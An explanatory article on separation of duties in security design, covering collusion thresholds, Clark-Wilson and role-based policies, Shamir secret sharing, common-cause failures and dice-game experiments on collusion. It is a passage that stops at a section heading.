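# Separation of duties and collusion: why secure systems are built so that betrayal needs many conspirators

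## What separation of duties is and why security engineers count conspirators

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that at least two parties must complete it together. Companies use it against embezzlement, armed forces use it so that no officer can fire a nuclear weapon alone, and computer engineers use it to limit what any one employee or supplier can do with the data in their care. Accountants often call it segregation of duties.

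The textbook case is purchasing, which David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, an accountant, described in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). A purchase involves four jobs: authorising the order, recording that the goods came, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who does all four can order goods from a company that does not exist and then pay it. The books will balance, and nobody will notice that the goods are missing until someone counts the stock. Clark and Wilson proposed giving the four jobs to four people and holding back the payment until the other three steps are in order, so that paying a fictitious company requires a conspiracy.

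Security engineers count conspirators rather than signatures because a fraud can need fewer dishonest people than the process has steps. Anderson (2020), in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes a fuller version of the same purchasing process, involving five people. A line manager decides to buy, a purchasing clerk raises the order, a store clerk records the delivery, an accounts clerk compares the invoice with the order and the receipt and raises a cheque, and the accounts manager signs it. Suppose the line manager is the crook. The purchasing clerk will order whatever the manager asks for. If the store clerk agrees to record a delivery that never came, and an invoice arrives in the post, the accounts clerk has three documents that agree and no reason to object. The fraud needs only two dishonest people, and the other three do their jobs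 honestly.

A *party* is any person, organisation, supplier or program that holds authority in a system and could misuse it. An *insider* is someone who already has legitimate access. The term covers an employee who steals, one who acts under threat, and one whose account an attacker has taken over, because all three present the same credentials. *Collusion* means two or more parties working together to do what none of them is allowed to do alone. The *collusion threshold* is the size of the smallest group of parties that can bring about a forbidden outcome by any route. In the purchasing example it is two, provided that no route needs only one party. If a database administrator can write a payment straight into the bank's queue, the threshold is one, however carefully the company has arranged its purchasing.

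### Banks, missiles and the two keys

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, traces the idea to the protection of money and valuables, although most people probably associate it with missile crews. Anderson goes back much further, to the communal storehouses of the ancient Middle East, where the keeper sealed tokens for a farmer's goods inside a clay envelope and later broke the seal in front of a witness. Medieval trading firms that had outgrown the owner's family used double-entry bookkeeping to control hired managers. Every transaction goes into one book as a credit and another as a debit, and the totals have to cancel out. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the two books, so a clerk who wanted to hide a theft usually needed a colleague's help.

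Anderson distinguishes two ways of dividing a task. In *functional separation*, people carry out different steps that complement one another, as in purchasing. In *dual control*, two or more people authorise the same act together. His banking example of dual control is the letter of guarantee, by which one bank promises to cover a loan made by another if the borrower defaults. No single manager may issue one, because a crook with a corruptly obtained guarantee can plunder the loan account slowly. The lending bank watches the account, but the guaranteeing bank's money is at risk, so nobody raises the alarm until the borrower defaults. Banks are more relaxed where a theft shows up quickly. A cashier can easily pocket cash, so the bank counts the money every evening before the cashier goes home.

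The military version, usually called the two-person rule, is dual control in its strictest form. Two launch officers must turn their keys at the same moment, in consoles too far apart for one person to reach both. Smith (2012) shows a photograph of the safe that held the launch codes for a Titan II missile, with two padlocks so that neither member of the launch team could get the codes alone. US Air Force policy also requires both people to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong, since someone who cannot follow a colleague's work can add little more than a signature.

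In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included this practice among eight design principles for shared computers. They called it separation of privilege and argued that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs a single key. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, though the idea was older, as their examples of safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons show. The owner of a locked mechanism can keep the two keys apart and make different "programs, organizations, or individuals" responsible for them, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information.

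That reason applies whether a clerk makes a mistake, falls for a caller's trick or steals. In each case the clerk has only one key, so the designer doesn't need to guess which kind of failure to expect. As "from then on" indicates, the protection begins once the keys are in separate hands. It also assumes that whoever fitted the lock kept no copies.

Separation of privilege is slightly broader than separation of duties. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to any situation in which two or more conditions must hold before access is granted. Requiring both a password and a badge would qualify, even though one employee may have both. Lampson, in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, gives the narrower meaning as "trusting only two different people when they act together". Smith found that authors often define the various terms identically and illustrate them with the same examples.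 This is usually harmless, but it matters when counting conspirators, because one person who holds both keys can betray a two-key system alone.

### Two neighbouring principles

Security textbooks tend to list separation of duties alongside least privilege and defence in depth, and discussions of real systems often run them together.

Least privilege means giving every person and program only the authority that the job requires, which limits the damage that a mistake or a theft can do. But some jobs require dangerous authority, and least privilege can't remove it. A clerk whose only power is to release payments can still release a false one. Separation of duties divides that remaining power among more than one person.

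Defence in depth, as Smith describes it, means building independent layers of protection, all of which an attacker must defeat. If an office has a fence, a guarded door and a password on the computer, a burglar has to get past them one after another, and each makes the burglary harder. But an employee with a badge and a password is allowed past all three. Against that employee, the office has a collusion threshold of one, and a second fence would not change that. The Titan safe, by contrast, has a single layer but a threshold of two.

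Separation of duties differs from layered defense because it requires another person's cooperation. A thief who has one padlock key must persuade, deceive or force the person with the other, who may refuse and may also report the approach. Getting through another layer, by contrast, takes skill and time. A designer can combine the two principles by putting different parties in charge of different layers, but you can't tell from the number of layers alone how many people would have to betray the system.

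### What Clark and Wilson conceded

Clark and Wilson turned the commercial practice into a formal model of computer security. Users may change a protected record only through approved procedures, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which record. Separation of duties depends on the company filling in that list so that no user can complete a sensitive task alone. Whoever certifies a procedure as correct may not run it. The system also records each change in a log that users can add to but not alter. Anderson points out that the model calls for an "appropriate" separation without defining one, and that systematic advice is hard to find in the accounting literature as well. The big accountancy firms give their clients checklists, and a typical company maintains about 300 controls.

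Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation of duties does not work when employees collude. For that reason, auditors attach a standard disclaimer saying that they certify a system on the assumption that nobody has colluded. Clark and Wilson granted that this assumption might look risky, but replied that separation of duties had proved very effective against fraud in practice. That is a judgement from experience, and experiments and fraud records are needed to establish how readily people collude.

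They also proposed choosing the participants at random, so that people who plan to collude can do so safely only by chance. A store clerk who works with the same purchaser every day has years to find out whether the purchaser would collude. If the company draws the purchaser from a pool of ten each morning, a crooked pair must wait until chance puts them together or recruit more of the pool, and each new recruit might go to the police. Banks use versions of this. According to Anderson, banks in most countries can move staff between tasks at random, and they force staff to take at least a week's holiday each year with no access to the building or the computers. Their call centres assign customers to staff at random, which makes it hard for a clerk to collude with a friend who rings in.

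Random selection has drawbacks. The company needs a pool of people who can all do the job, and someone must run the draw. A person who can fix the draw can put the conspirators together on any chosen day, so engineers must count that person as another possible conspirator.

### Why two may be too few

In November 1983 six armed robbers entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held the keys to the vault, and each knew part of the combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both of them, and the guards gave in. Pedersen recounts that an employee had told the gang which two guards to pick. In December 2004 another gang took hostage the relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast. Both officials had vault keys, and they let the robbers in to take £26.5 million. None of the four key holders wanted to steal anything. A gang that can threaten one person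 can often threaten two, so needing a second key holder made the robberies harder, but by less than needing a second willing thief would have.

Computers make it even easier to compromise two people at once. Anderson describes a fast-growing fraud of the 2010s in which attackers sent deceptive emails to the accounts staff of medium-sized firms, took over the machines of two clerks, and then sent many payments small enough to escape the bank's attention. A typical attack might net half a million. Taking over two computers is simpler than corrupting two clerks, especially when the firm's machines all have the same configuration and the same missing updates, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the other. Engineers call this a *common cause*, meaning a single event, flaw or attacker that makes several supposedly separate parties fail together.

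A fraudster can also bypass the approvers. A system administrator can create two fictitious users and have them approve each other's payment. If all the ledgers are views of a single database, duties may be separated only in the screens that ordinary staff use, and anyone with a database editor and access to the machine can change the figures directly. When the cash machines fail at a weekend, the engineer on call gets access to the live system from home. Banks in California stopped honouring customers' requests for two signatures on a cheque after installing new processing equipment. Anderson estimates that a real bank has thirty or forty people it has to trust, including the chief executive, the chief dealer and the top system administrators. He advises banks to know who these people are, keep their number small, pay them well and watch them discreetly.

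Requiring three approvers instead of two, or even ten, therefore helps only against thieves who go through the approvers. The number of conspirators a theft needs depends on the easiest route, and the administrator's route still takes one person. To find such routes, an engineer has to ask who could change the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of asking whether there is any way that O'Hara could access file X. The engineer has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may change that list, and so on.

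For a company today, the exercise produces a list that extends well beyond the staff who handle the data. It includes the administrators who grant those staff their permissions and, if the company rents its computers, the cloud operator, whose employees control the machines. It also includes the software suppliers, who can ship an update that runs with the system's full authority, and the makers of the chips on which every access check runs. Some of the programs on the list are now AI systems that run commands and change files with their own privileges.

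Each new party can raise or lower the threshold, the number of conspirators needed to read the data. If a supplier can read the data alone, the threshold falls to one. If the company can arrange for the supplier and the administrator to each need the other's help, the supplier's involvement makes betrayal harder. Much of modern security design tries to make parties who could act alone depend on one another. Carried far enough, this would leave the data readable only to a conspiracy of employees, cloud operators and chip makers, which designers hope nobody could assemble. The likelihood of such a conspiracy depends on how independent its members are as well as how many it needs.

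### Protecting data from change and from disclosure

Most early work on separation of duties was about false entries. Anderson describes bookkeeping as a field where the integrity of the records matters most and confidentiality matters little. Clark and Wilson wrote their paper partly to establish that commercial firms care most about fraud and error, whereas military rules had developed around secrecy. The theft of secrets is a harder problem for separation of duties because of what happens after the controls fail.

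An engineer who slips a false payment into a bank's queue will usually set off an alarm within a day or two, when the books fail to balance, and money-laundering checks at the receiving bank limit how much the engineer can keep. Banks seldom recover all the money. A fraudster who subverted two Lloyds Bank employees stole at least £113 million from its business customers between 2013 and 2015, and only £47 million came back. Still, because a bank can reverse entries and return money, it can rely on detection and recovery to make up for some weakness in prevention.

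Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft. Finding out later may not help either. Saltzer and Schroeder considered mechanisms that only record a compromise, and gave the example of a tactical plan, which a commander can replace after learning that the enemy has it. A password can also be replaced, but a patient's medical history cannot. Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed controls on information after its release, such as stopping a tax adviser from passing a client's income figures to a firm that prepares mailing lists, but reported that computer systems with such controls were rare and their mechanisms incomplete. The "Top Secret" stamp on a document works mainly through the threat of punishment. Protecting a secret therefore depends almost entirely on preventing the first unauthorised reading.

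Checking is also harder when the aim is to keep a secret. An accountant who wants accurate records can have a second clerk keep a second set of books and compare the two, but every extra copy or reader of a secret is another way it can leak. The Titan safe has this problem. It takes both crew members to open it, but once they have lawfully done so and read the codes, either can leak them alone.

Staff in bank call centres must take a customer through security questions before they can open the customer's record, so access in effect requires both the clerk and the customer. Well-run banks also forbid staff to bring phones, or even pens and paper, to their desks. This prevents a clerk from copying thousands of records, though the clerk could still memorise one.

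## The theory: the smallest group that can break in, and how likely it is to form

Suppose a hospital keeps an encrypted archive of medical records on computers rented from a cloud company. To decrypt a record, an engineer has to start a job and an approver has to confirm it. The job runs inside an *enclave*, an area of the processor meant to hide data in use even from whoever operates the machine. Before releasing the key to an enclave, the hospital checks an *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware about which software the enclave is running. Every night a backup operator copies the archive and its key to the same tape so the hospital can restore the records after a fire.

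The engineer and the approver could read the records by running a job that no patient needs. Neither the cloud administrator nor the chip maker could read them alone, because the enclave hides the data from the administrator and the chip maker has no access to the machine. Together, they could read the records if the chip maker signed a false attestation for spying software run by the administrator, because the hospital would then hand over the key. The backup operator can take the tape home and read it without anyone's help.

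A *sufficient group* is a set of parties that can together bring about a given outcome, in this case reading a record without permission. It is *minimal* if removing any member makes it fail. The engineer, the approver and a hospital porter form a sufficient group, but it is not minimal because the other two don't need the porter. The archive has three minimal groups: the engineer with the approver, the cloud administrator with the chip maker, and the backup operator alone. The *collusion threshold* is the size of the smallest minimal group, which here is 1 because the backup operator can act alone.

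Engineers who study accidents in machinery count in the same way. They draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate marks a point where several things must all go wrong, and an OR gate marks a point where any one of them is enough. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a guide from the engineering society IEEE, explains that analysts use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident. A combination with only one member is a single point of failure, as the backup operator is for the archive.

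Missing a route can only make the calculated threshold too high, because the true minimum covers every route, including those nobody wrote down. The count also has to cover every state the system can be in. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting to AI agents and takes the minimum over all the states that a configuration permits. If the hospital's engineers load the key by hand one night a year to move the archive to new machines, the lower threshold that night is the threshold for the whole year.

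To close the backup route, the hospital can leave the key off the tape and require the engineer and the approver to take part in every restoration. It also has to destroy the old tapes, because the old key will still open them even after the hospital changes it. The backup operator, the engineer and the approver could still read a tape together, but the engineer and the approver can break in without the operator, so the three are not a minimal group. The only minimal groups left are the two pairs, so the threshold rises to two.

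If the hospital adds a second approver, betraying the archive from inside takes three people. The threshold stays at two, because the cloud administrator and the chip maker can still break in together without an approver. To raise it to three, the hospital would also have to make their route require a third party, for instance by splitting the key between enclaves on two makers' chips. The records are safe as long as every minimal group contains at least one party who will refuse to take part.

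### Dividing permissions

Organisations usually enforce separation of duties through permissions, which software can check. Nash and Poland (1990), in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, compared two ways of doing this in a purchasing department, where someone enters each invoice, someone verifies it against the goods and the agreed price, and someone authorises the payment. Under *static* separation, clerks only enter invoices, purchasing officers only verify them and supervisors only authorise payments. Nash and Poland remarked that real offices are usually more flexible. When paperwork piles up, an idle purchasing officer will enter invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but nobody performs two steps on the same invoice. Under *dynamic* separation, the system enforces this rule by recording who has handled each invoice and barring them from its other steps.

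Either way, three people have to handle the invoice, but dynamic separation allows more combinations of people. In a department with four clerks, three officers and two supervisors, 24 different trios can process a payment under static separation and 37 under dynamic separation. The additional trios include two supervisors with a clerk, and two officers with a supervisor. This gives the office more flexibility, but it also gives a dishonest supervisor more potential partners.

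*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, turns static separation into a condition that a program can test. A policy lists the n permissions that a task requires and sets a number k. The system complies if no k − 1 users hold all n permissions between them. In the paper's example, a purchase needs four permissions (to order, to record the invoice, to check the goods and to pay), and the company wants at least three people involved, so k is 3. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can check goods and pay. Bob works in accounting and in quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. Nobody can both order and pay, but Alice and Bob can complete the purchase between them, so the system violates the policy.

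A snapshot of permissions can also miss someone acting alone. Suppose Bob places an order and then changes jobs, losing the right to order and gaining the right to pay. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can pay for his own order. Li and colleagues suggested that when someone loses a permission, the system should either remove the unfinished tasks that involve it or keep a history of them, which amounts to dynamic separation.

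Checking such policies gets harder quickly as k grows. In a company of 1,000 people, an auditor must examine 1,000 sets of permissions to check whether anyone can act alone, 499,500 combinations to rule out pairs, and more than 166 million to rule out trios. The work is manageable for small k, but Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case.

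Many companies take a shortcut and declare certain roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. A program can check this rule one person at a time, but whether the rule enforces the policy depends on what each role can do. If someone later lets the paying role place orders too, one person can do both, even though the list of exclusive roles hasn't changed. Some systems only stop a user from activating two exclusive roles in the same session. Li and colleagues pointed out that a user of such a system can do half the task, log out, and log in again under the other role.

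They also assumed that holding one permission never gives someone another. The right to edit the permission table breaks that assumption. A policy with k = 3 therefore guarantees a collusion threshold of three only if no administrator can rewrite the table and no tape is outside the system.

In *Beyond Separation of Duty*, Li and Wang set the requirement for the task as a whole: any set of users who can finish it must have at least k members. A designer can then choose the individual steps, but has to check every branch of the procedure. If the hospital's software has an "urgent" option that skips the approver, the two-person policy fails even though the normal procedure is sound.

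Li and Wang also wanted policies to specify who takes part as well as how many. Their notation can require either one manager or two different clerks. It also distinguishes "a manager and a clerk, who may be the same person" from "a manager and someone else who is a clerk", which people often confuse in ordinary prose. They gave three readings of the rule that a task requires two accountants: exactly two accountants and nobody else, two accountants and anyone who joins them, or two or more people who are all accountants.

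For a payment, the loosest reading does little harm, since an extra participant is another witness. But a hospital would want to keep unqualified people out of a job involving a medical record, because anyone who takes part can read it. Static permissions can't keep them out, because adding a person to a group never takes permissions away from it. The hospital would have to track who takes part in each job.

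### Splitting a key into shares

Permissions work only while the software enforces them, so whoever controls the software can ignore them. Cryptography can instead build the threshold into the key.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that it opens only when at least six of them are present. If they use padlocks, there must be a lock for every group of five that none of its members can open. Eleven people form 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist must carry a key to the lock for every group they don't belong to, which makes 252 keys. These numbers grow exponentially as more scientists join.

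Shamir's alternative is a *k-of-n scheme*, in which any k of n holders can recover the secret and fewer than k learn nothing about it. The simplest version relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 5 and the hospital wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. It picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 11).

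"Modulo 11" means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and the three holders get its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 5 + 3 = 8
- f(2) = 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves 0
- f(3) = 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 3

If the first two holders combine their shares, they see the line go from 8 to 0 in one step, so its slope is −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5, the secret. Any other pair of holders can do the same.

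Working alone, the first holder knows only that the line has height 8 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would need a slope of 8, a secret of 1 would need a slope of 7, and so on down to a slope of 0 for a secret of 8. A secret of 9 would need a slope of 10, since 9 + 10 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11, and a secret of 10 would need a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the hospital chose the slope at random from all eleven, so the share gives the holder no reason to think one secret more likely than another.

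The remainders are essential because, with ordinary whole numbers and a slope that is never negative, anyone holding a share of 8 would know that the secret was at most 8. The slope must also be allowed to be zero, even though every share then equals the secret. If the hospital never chose zero, anyone holding a share of 8 would know that the secret was not 8.

For larger thresholds, Shamir replaced the line with a curve that takes k points to determine. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola gives a 3-of-n scheme. A real key would be far larger than 5, and the hospital would replace 11 with a prime number larger than the key. The argument about a single share also applies to any k − 1 shares. They fit every possible key equally well, so a faster computer would not help a thief who has them.

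The holders can also change their shares without changing the secret. Suppose they add the line 4x, which is zero at x = 0. The new line is 5 + 7x, and the shares become 1, 8 and 4. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 8, and later steals the second holder's new share, also 8, will get a flat line and conclude that the secret is 8 instead of 5. Shamir recommended frequent changes for this reason. The online notes *Shamir Secret Sharing* describe a *proactive* version, in which an attacker has to corrupt enough holders within a single period between changes, instead of collecting shares over the whole life of the key. This only works if the holders destroy their old shares.

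Whoever creates the shares knows the secret and could betray it alone. The holders can avoid this by each choosing a random line and dealing shares of it to the others. Each holder then adds up the shares they received, and the sum is their share of a key that nobody has seen.

The number of shares needed can also differ from the number of people needed. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one, with three shares required to sign a cheque. Any three executives could sign together, as could a vice-president and one other executive, but the president could sign alone, so the collusion threshold is one even though signing takes three shares.

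### Using the key without rebuilding it

In Shamir's cheque-signing example, each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the company's signing key. Three of them put their cards into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys its "temporary copy". Shamir noted that the device holds no secret between signatures, so it needs no protection from inspection. He also noted that a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a signature.

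That holds only while the device works as intended. A technician who alters it beforehand can make it keep a copy of the key when three honest executives next sign an ordinary cheque, and can then sign anything alone. The stored key is divided, but the executives reassemble it on one machine each time they use it, so whoever controls that machine is a minimal group of one. A *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them, makes the key much harder to copy, but the company then has to count the module's maker as a party.

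*Threshold signing* lets holders sign without rebuilding the key. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts. In a toy example with the earlier shares, the first and third holders, with shares 8 and 3, could recover the key by adding 7 times the first share to 5 times the third, since 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which is 5 modulo 11. If signing a message meant multiplying it by the key, signing the message 2 with the whole key would give 2 × 5 = 10.

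The two holders can produce the same signature by doing their calculations separately, so that no machine ever holds the key. The first computes 7 × 8 × 2 = 112, which leaves 2, and the third computes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, which leaves 8. They send out these two numbers, which add up to 10.

This toy scheme would be useless in practice, because anyone who sees the message and the signature can divide 10 by 2 to get the key. Real schemes use operations that are easy to perform but infeasible to undo, so the partial signatures don't reveal the shares. A technician who takes over one holder's machine gets one share, but still can't sign anything without another holder.

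*Joint computation* extends the idea to other calculations. Suppose the line 4 + 2x splits a second secret, 4, into shares 6, 8 and 10. If each holder adds their two shares, the results are 3, 8 and 2 modulo 11. These are shares of 9, the sum of the secrets, so the holders have added two numbers that none of them knows. Multiplication takes extra rounds of messages, but the holders can combine addition and multiplication to do any calculation a computer can do, though considerably more slowly.

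The hospital could use joint computation to count the patients with a certain disease without decrypting any record on one machine. But the doctor treating a patient has to see the whole record and can then leak it alone, just as either member of the Titan crew could leak the launch codes. Joint computation is most useful where people need only a result, such as a signature or a total.

### Independence and common causes

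Suppose each party has a 5% chance of being corrupt in a given year. Threatened staff and stolen accounts count as corrupt too. If three parties are independent, the chance that all three are corrupt is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%, about one in 8,000. For ten independent parties it is about one in ten trillion. Calculations like this make large conspiracies seem practically impossible.

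Multiplying together each person's probability of betrayal is valid only if their decisions are independent. Reliability engineers learned to distrust such calculations because machines with several backup parts failed far more often than multiplication predicted. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that a common cause can cancel the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry led the work on measuring such failures. The simple *beta-factor model* assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures come from events that disable all the components at once.

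Suppose a tenth of each party's 5% risk comes from a common cause. There is then a 0.5% chance that the common cause corrupts everyone, and each party has a separate 4.5% risk of its own. The chance that three parties are all corrupt is roughly

0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051,

or about 0.5%. That is forty times the figure for independent parties. With ten parties the separate risks almost vanish, but the common cause remains, so the chance is still 0.5%. The hospital could hire seven more approvers and hardly change it. If it kept the original three and reduced the common cause from a tenth of the risk to a hundredth, the chance would fall to about 0.06%.

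Engineers look for similarities to find common causes of failure. According to a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, groups of components prone to failing together are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For the hospital's engineer and approver, the equivalents would be a shared employer, laptop model, update service and office. The cloud administrator and the chip maker are also a pair, but they have less in common, so they are probably less likely to fail together.

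The common cause is often a party that nobody counted. If the engineer and the approver log in through the same service, whoever runs that service can impersonate both. A fault tree would show the service as a shared component, and a list of possible conspirators would include its operator as a minimal group of one.

The beta-factor model was built for pumps and valves, whose joint failures are accidental. An attacker who needs three accounts will search for a flaw that opens all of them, so past records of how often accounts failed together may understate the risk from a determined attacker. The 5% and the tenth used here are also illustrations, and a real organisation would struggle to measure either.

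The chance of betrayal depends on the number of minimal groups as well as their size. If each party in the archive has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the original design has a 5.5% chance of betrayal, nearly all of it from the backup operator. Closing the backup route reduces this to 0.5%, split equally between the two remaining pairs. Suppose the hospital then lets any of ten people approve a job, to avoid waiting for a single approver. The threshold is still two, but a corrupt engineer now has ten possible partners, and the overall chance rises to about 2.3%. Adding people this way makes a system less safe, whereas requiring all of them to approve every job would make it safer.

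### When key holders are away

The hospital had good reason to want more approvers, because any absence stops the work if everyone must take part. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, a 3-of-3 scheme works only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. A doctor who needs a record urgently would be refused about one time in four.

A 3-of-7 scheme, like the one for the internet's root key, works about 99.98% of the time under the same assumption. But seven people form 35 different trios, and any of them can betray the secret. With a 5% chance of corruption each, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.38%, thirty times the figure for 3-of-3. Raising the number of holders needed recovers most of the security:

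| Scheme | Enough holders present | Enough holders corrupt, if independent | Enough holders corrupt, if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.98% | 0.38% | 0.78% |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.019% | 0.51% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

A 4-of-7 scheme is nearly as hard to betray as 3-of-3 and almost always works. It follows Shamir's suggestion of setting n to 2k − 1, so the holders can recover the key after losing three shares, but a thief who steals three learns nothing. The last column shows that once the holders share a tenth of their risk, requiring five shares instead of four reduces availability for the hospital somewhat and adds almost no protection against betrayal.

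A corrupt holder can also do harm by refusing to take part. In a 3-of-3 scheme, any one holder can withhold a share and demand a ransom for the records. In a 4-of-7 scheme, four holders must refuse before the others are blocked. Shamir saw threshold schemes as a way to balance power in a group whose members distrust each other, since a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop it.

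Several absences can also have a common cause. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, which Li, Tripunitara and Wang began after Hurricane Katrina, examines how an organisation should assign permissions in case a disaster keeps some staff away. In their example, five people in a finance office hold different combinations of the three permissions needed to release funds, and nobody holds all three. If any two people are missing, the remaining three can still release the money. But if the three who can endorse a request are all missing, the other two cannot release it.

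They noted that a company needs both separation and availability rules, because it could satisfy any separation rule by giving nobody any permissions and any availability rule by giving everybody all of them. The number of absences a课task can tolerate depends on which of its required permissions has the fewest holders. If three people hold that permission, the task can still be done when any two people are absent. Working out how few people could commit a fraud is much harder, as the 166 million trios showed, so a company may discover that its separation rules block work long before it discovers that they don't prevent fraud.

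People get round rules that stop them working. Nash and Poland described a lunch break when the only person authorised to finish a transaction has already handled another part of it. They wrote that if the software won't let the work continue, staff will break the rules, for example by "borrowing" passwords. If two people know each other's passwords, either can do both steps alone, so the threshold is one even if the policy requires two. Nash and Poland's remedy was to let another authorised person redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it, so that the first person can do the later one.

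They also described the RGL250, a hand-held device that produced authentication codes for payment instructions between banks. Several thousand were in use. Each recognised up to twelve authorising officers in two teams, Green and Yellow, and every payment needed one officer from each team. Every morning a manager activated one or two officers per team, which limited who could act together without shrinking the pool. If each team has six members, there are 36 possible pairs, but at most four can act on a given day. A corrupt pair has to wait for a day when both are active, unless a manager is in the plot.

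### Recruitment, threats and false identities

All these figures assume that each person becomes corrupt by chance and that corrupt people will find each other. In practice, a thief usually has to recruit accomplices. Three officials who would each steal if asked may work together for years without discovering this about each other, which makes 0.0125% too high an estimate in that respect. But a thief can also persuade or bribe someone who would otherwise have stayed honest, which raises the probability of a conspiracy.

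Recruiting an accomplice is risky because the person approached may report it. Suppose that 30% of colleagues would agree to join a theft, 30% would refuse and keep quiet, and 40% would report the approach. The thief keeps asking until enough people agree or someone reports the thief. The chance of finding one accomplice before being reported is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4), or 43%. Each additional accomplice needed cuts that chance by more than half, to 18% for two and 8% for three.

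These percentages are invented, and only experiments and fraud records can show how readily people agree or report. The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently. A thief who already has two accomplices may find the next one easier to persuade, and relatives or old friends may agree without any risk of a report. An attacker who takes over people's accounts avoids the risk of being reported by a recruit, because he doesn't have to ask anyone to join.

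A gang that holds several families hostage at once, as in the Northern Bank robbery, can force several insiders to cooperate, so their betrayals have a common cause. Putting key holders in different cities makes such an attack harder because the gang has to be in several places at the same time. Adding holders to a k-of-n scheme without raising k makes the attack easier because the gang has more people to choose from.

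The count is also wrong if one person holds several identities. In a 2-of-3 scheme, someone who controls two of the accounts can recover the secret alone. Secret sharing cannot prevent this, because valid shares look the same whoever holds them. Li and Wang's distinction between one person with two roles and two different people has the same limit. A computer can compare only account names, so an administrator who has created a fictitious employee can count as two people. Before the hospital relies on a threshold of two, someone has to check that the engineer and the approver are two real people, and that person could also betray the archive by vouching for a false one.

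## Experiments and fraud records: how readily people collude

The calculations so far assume that a thief who needs one more accomplice is less likely to succeed. Economists and psychologists have tested this by comparing volunteers who could cheat with a partner to volunteers who could only cheat alone. In two of the main experiments, having a partner made cheating more common.

### Two players and two dice

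In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of students in Germany play twenty rounds of a dice game. In each round, player A rolled a die in private and typed a number into a computer. Player B saw that number, rolled another die in private and typed a number too. The experimenters then picked one round at random to pay out. If the two numbers in that round matched, each player received that many euros. If they differed, neither received anything.

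Honest pairs would have matched in one round out of six (16.7%), but the twenty pairs who played under these rules reported matches in 81.5% of rounds. Half of the B players reported a match all twenty times, which would happen to an honest player about once in four quadrillion games. The A players lied too, reporting an average of 5.02 when a fair die averages 3.5. A high number paid nothing without a match, so they evidently expected B to report one.

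Another 36 students played both parts themselves, rolling twice per round, and reported matches in 55% of rounds. Nobody in this game has a reason to hide a real match, so the figures roughly show how often people lied after a miss. Students playing alone reported about 46% of their misses as matches, and pairs about 78%.

Weisel and Shalvi attribute the difference to a conflict between telling the truth and helping a partner. A lie that also earns someone else €6 can feel like a kindness, and a partner who is obviously lying seems to give permission. All five B players whose partners reported only sixes reported a match every time, compared with five of the other fifteen. In one pair, both players had reported fours for five rounds. A then reported another four and B reported a six, giving up that round's money, apparently to suggest that sixes would pay better.

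Neither player in that pair had to make an incriminating proposal. The recruitment example in the previous section used a hypothetical 40% chance that a colleague would report an approach, but colleagues who can sound each other out in small steps may face a much lower risk of being reported.

Changing the pay made a large difference. When B received a flat €1 per round, matches fell to 41.5% of rounds, fewer than the solo players had reported. B still lied after roughly 30% of misses, though only A gained from it. When A received the flat pay instead, matches fell by about as much, although B still earned money from every match and could still fake one. So part of B's motive in the original game must have been A's profit. In the previous section's hospital, an approver on a fixed salary would be a real obstacle to a crooked engineer, but one who shared the engineer's bonus might be worse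 than no approver.

Students in Britain gave similar results, and doubling the payoffs did not change how often they cheated. Adding £2 to every outcome, so that even a miss paid something, seemed to reduce cheating a little, though the evidence was weak. Other researchers who repeated the main treatment found the same pattern but a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, and attributed part of the difference to the kind of people taking part.

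The dice game is an imperfect model of separation of duties because B can fake a match without A's help. It shows that having a partner can make a person more willing to cheat, but testing whether a two-person consent rule prevents corruption requires an experiment in which each person has a veto.

### Two officials and a bribe

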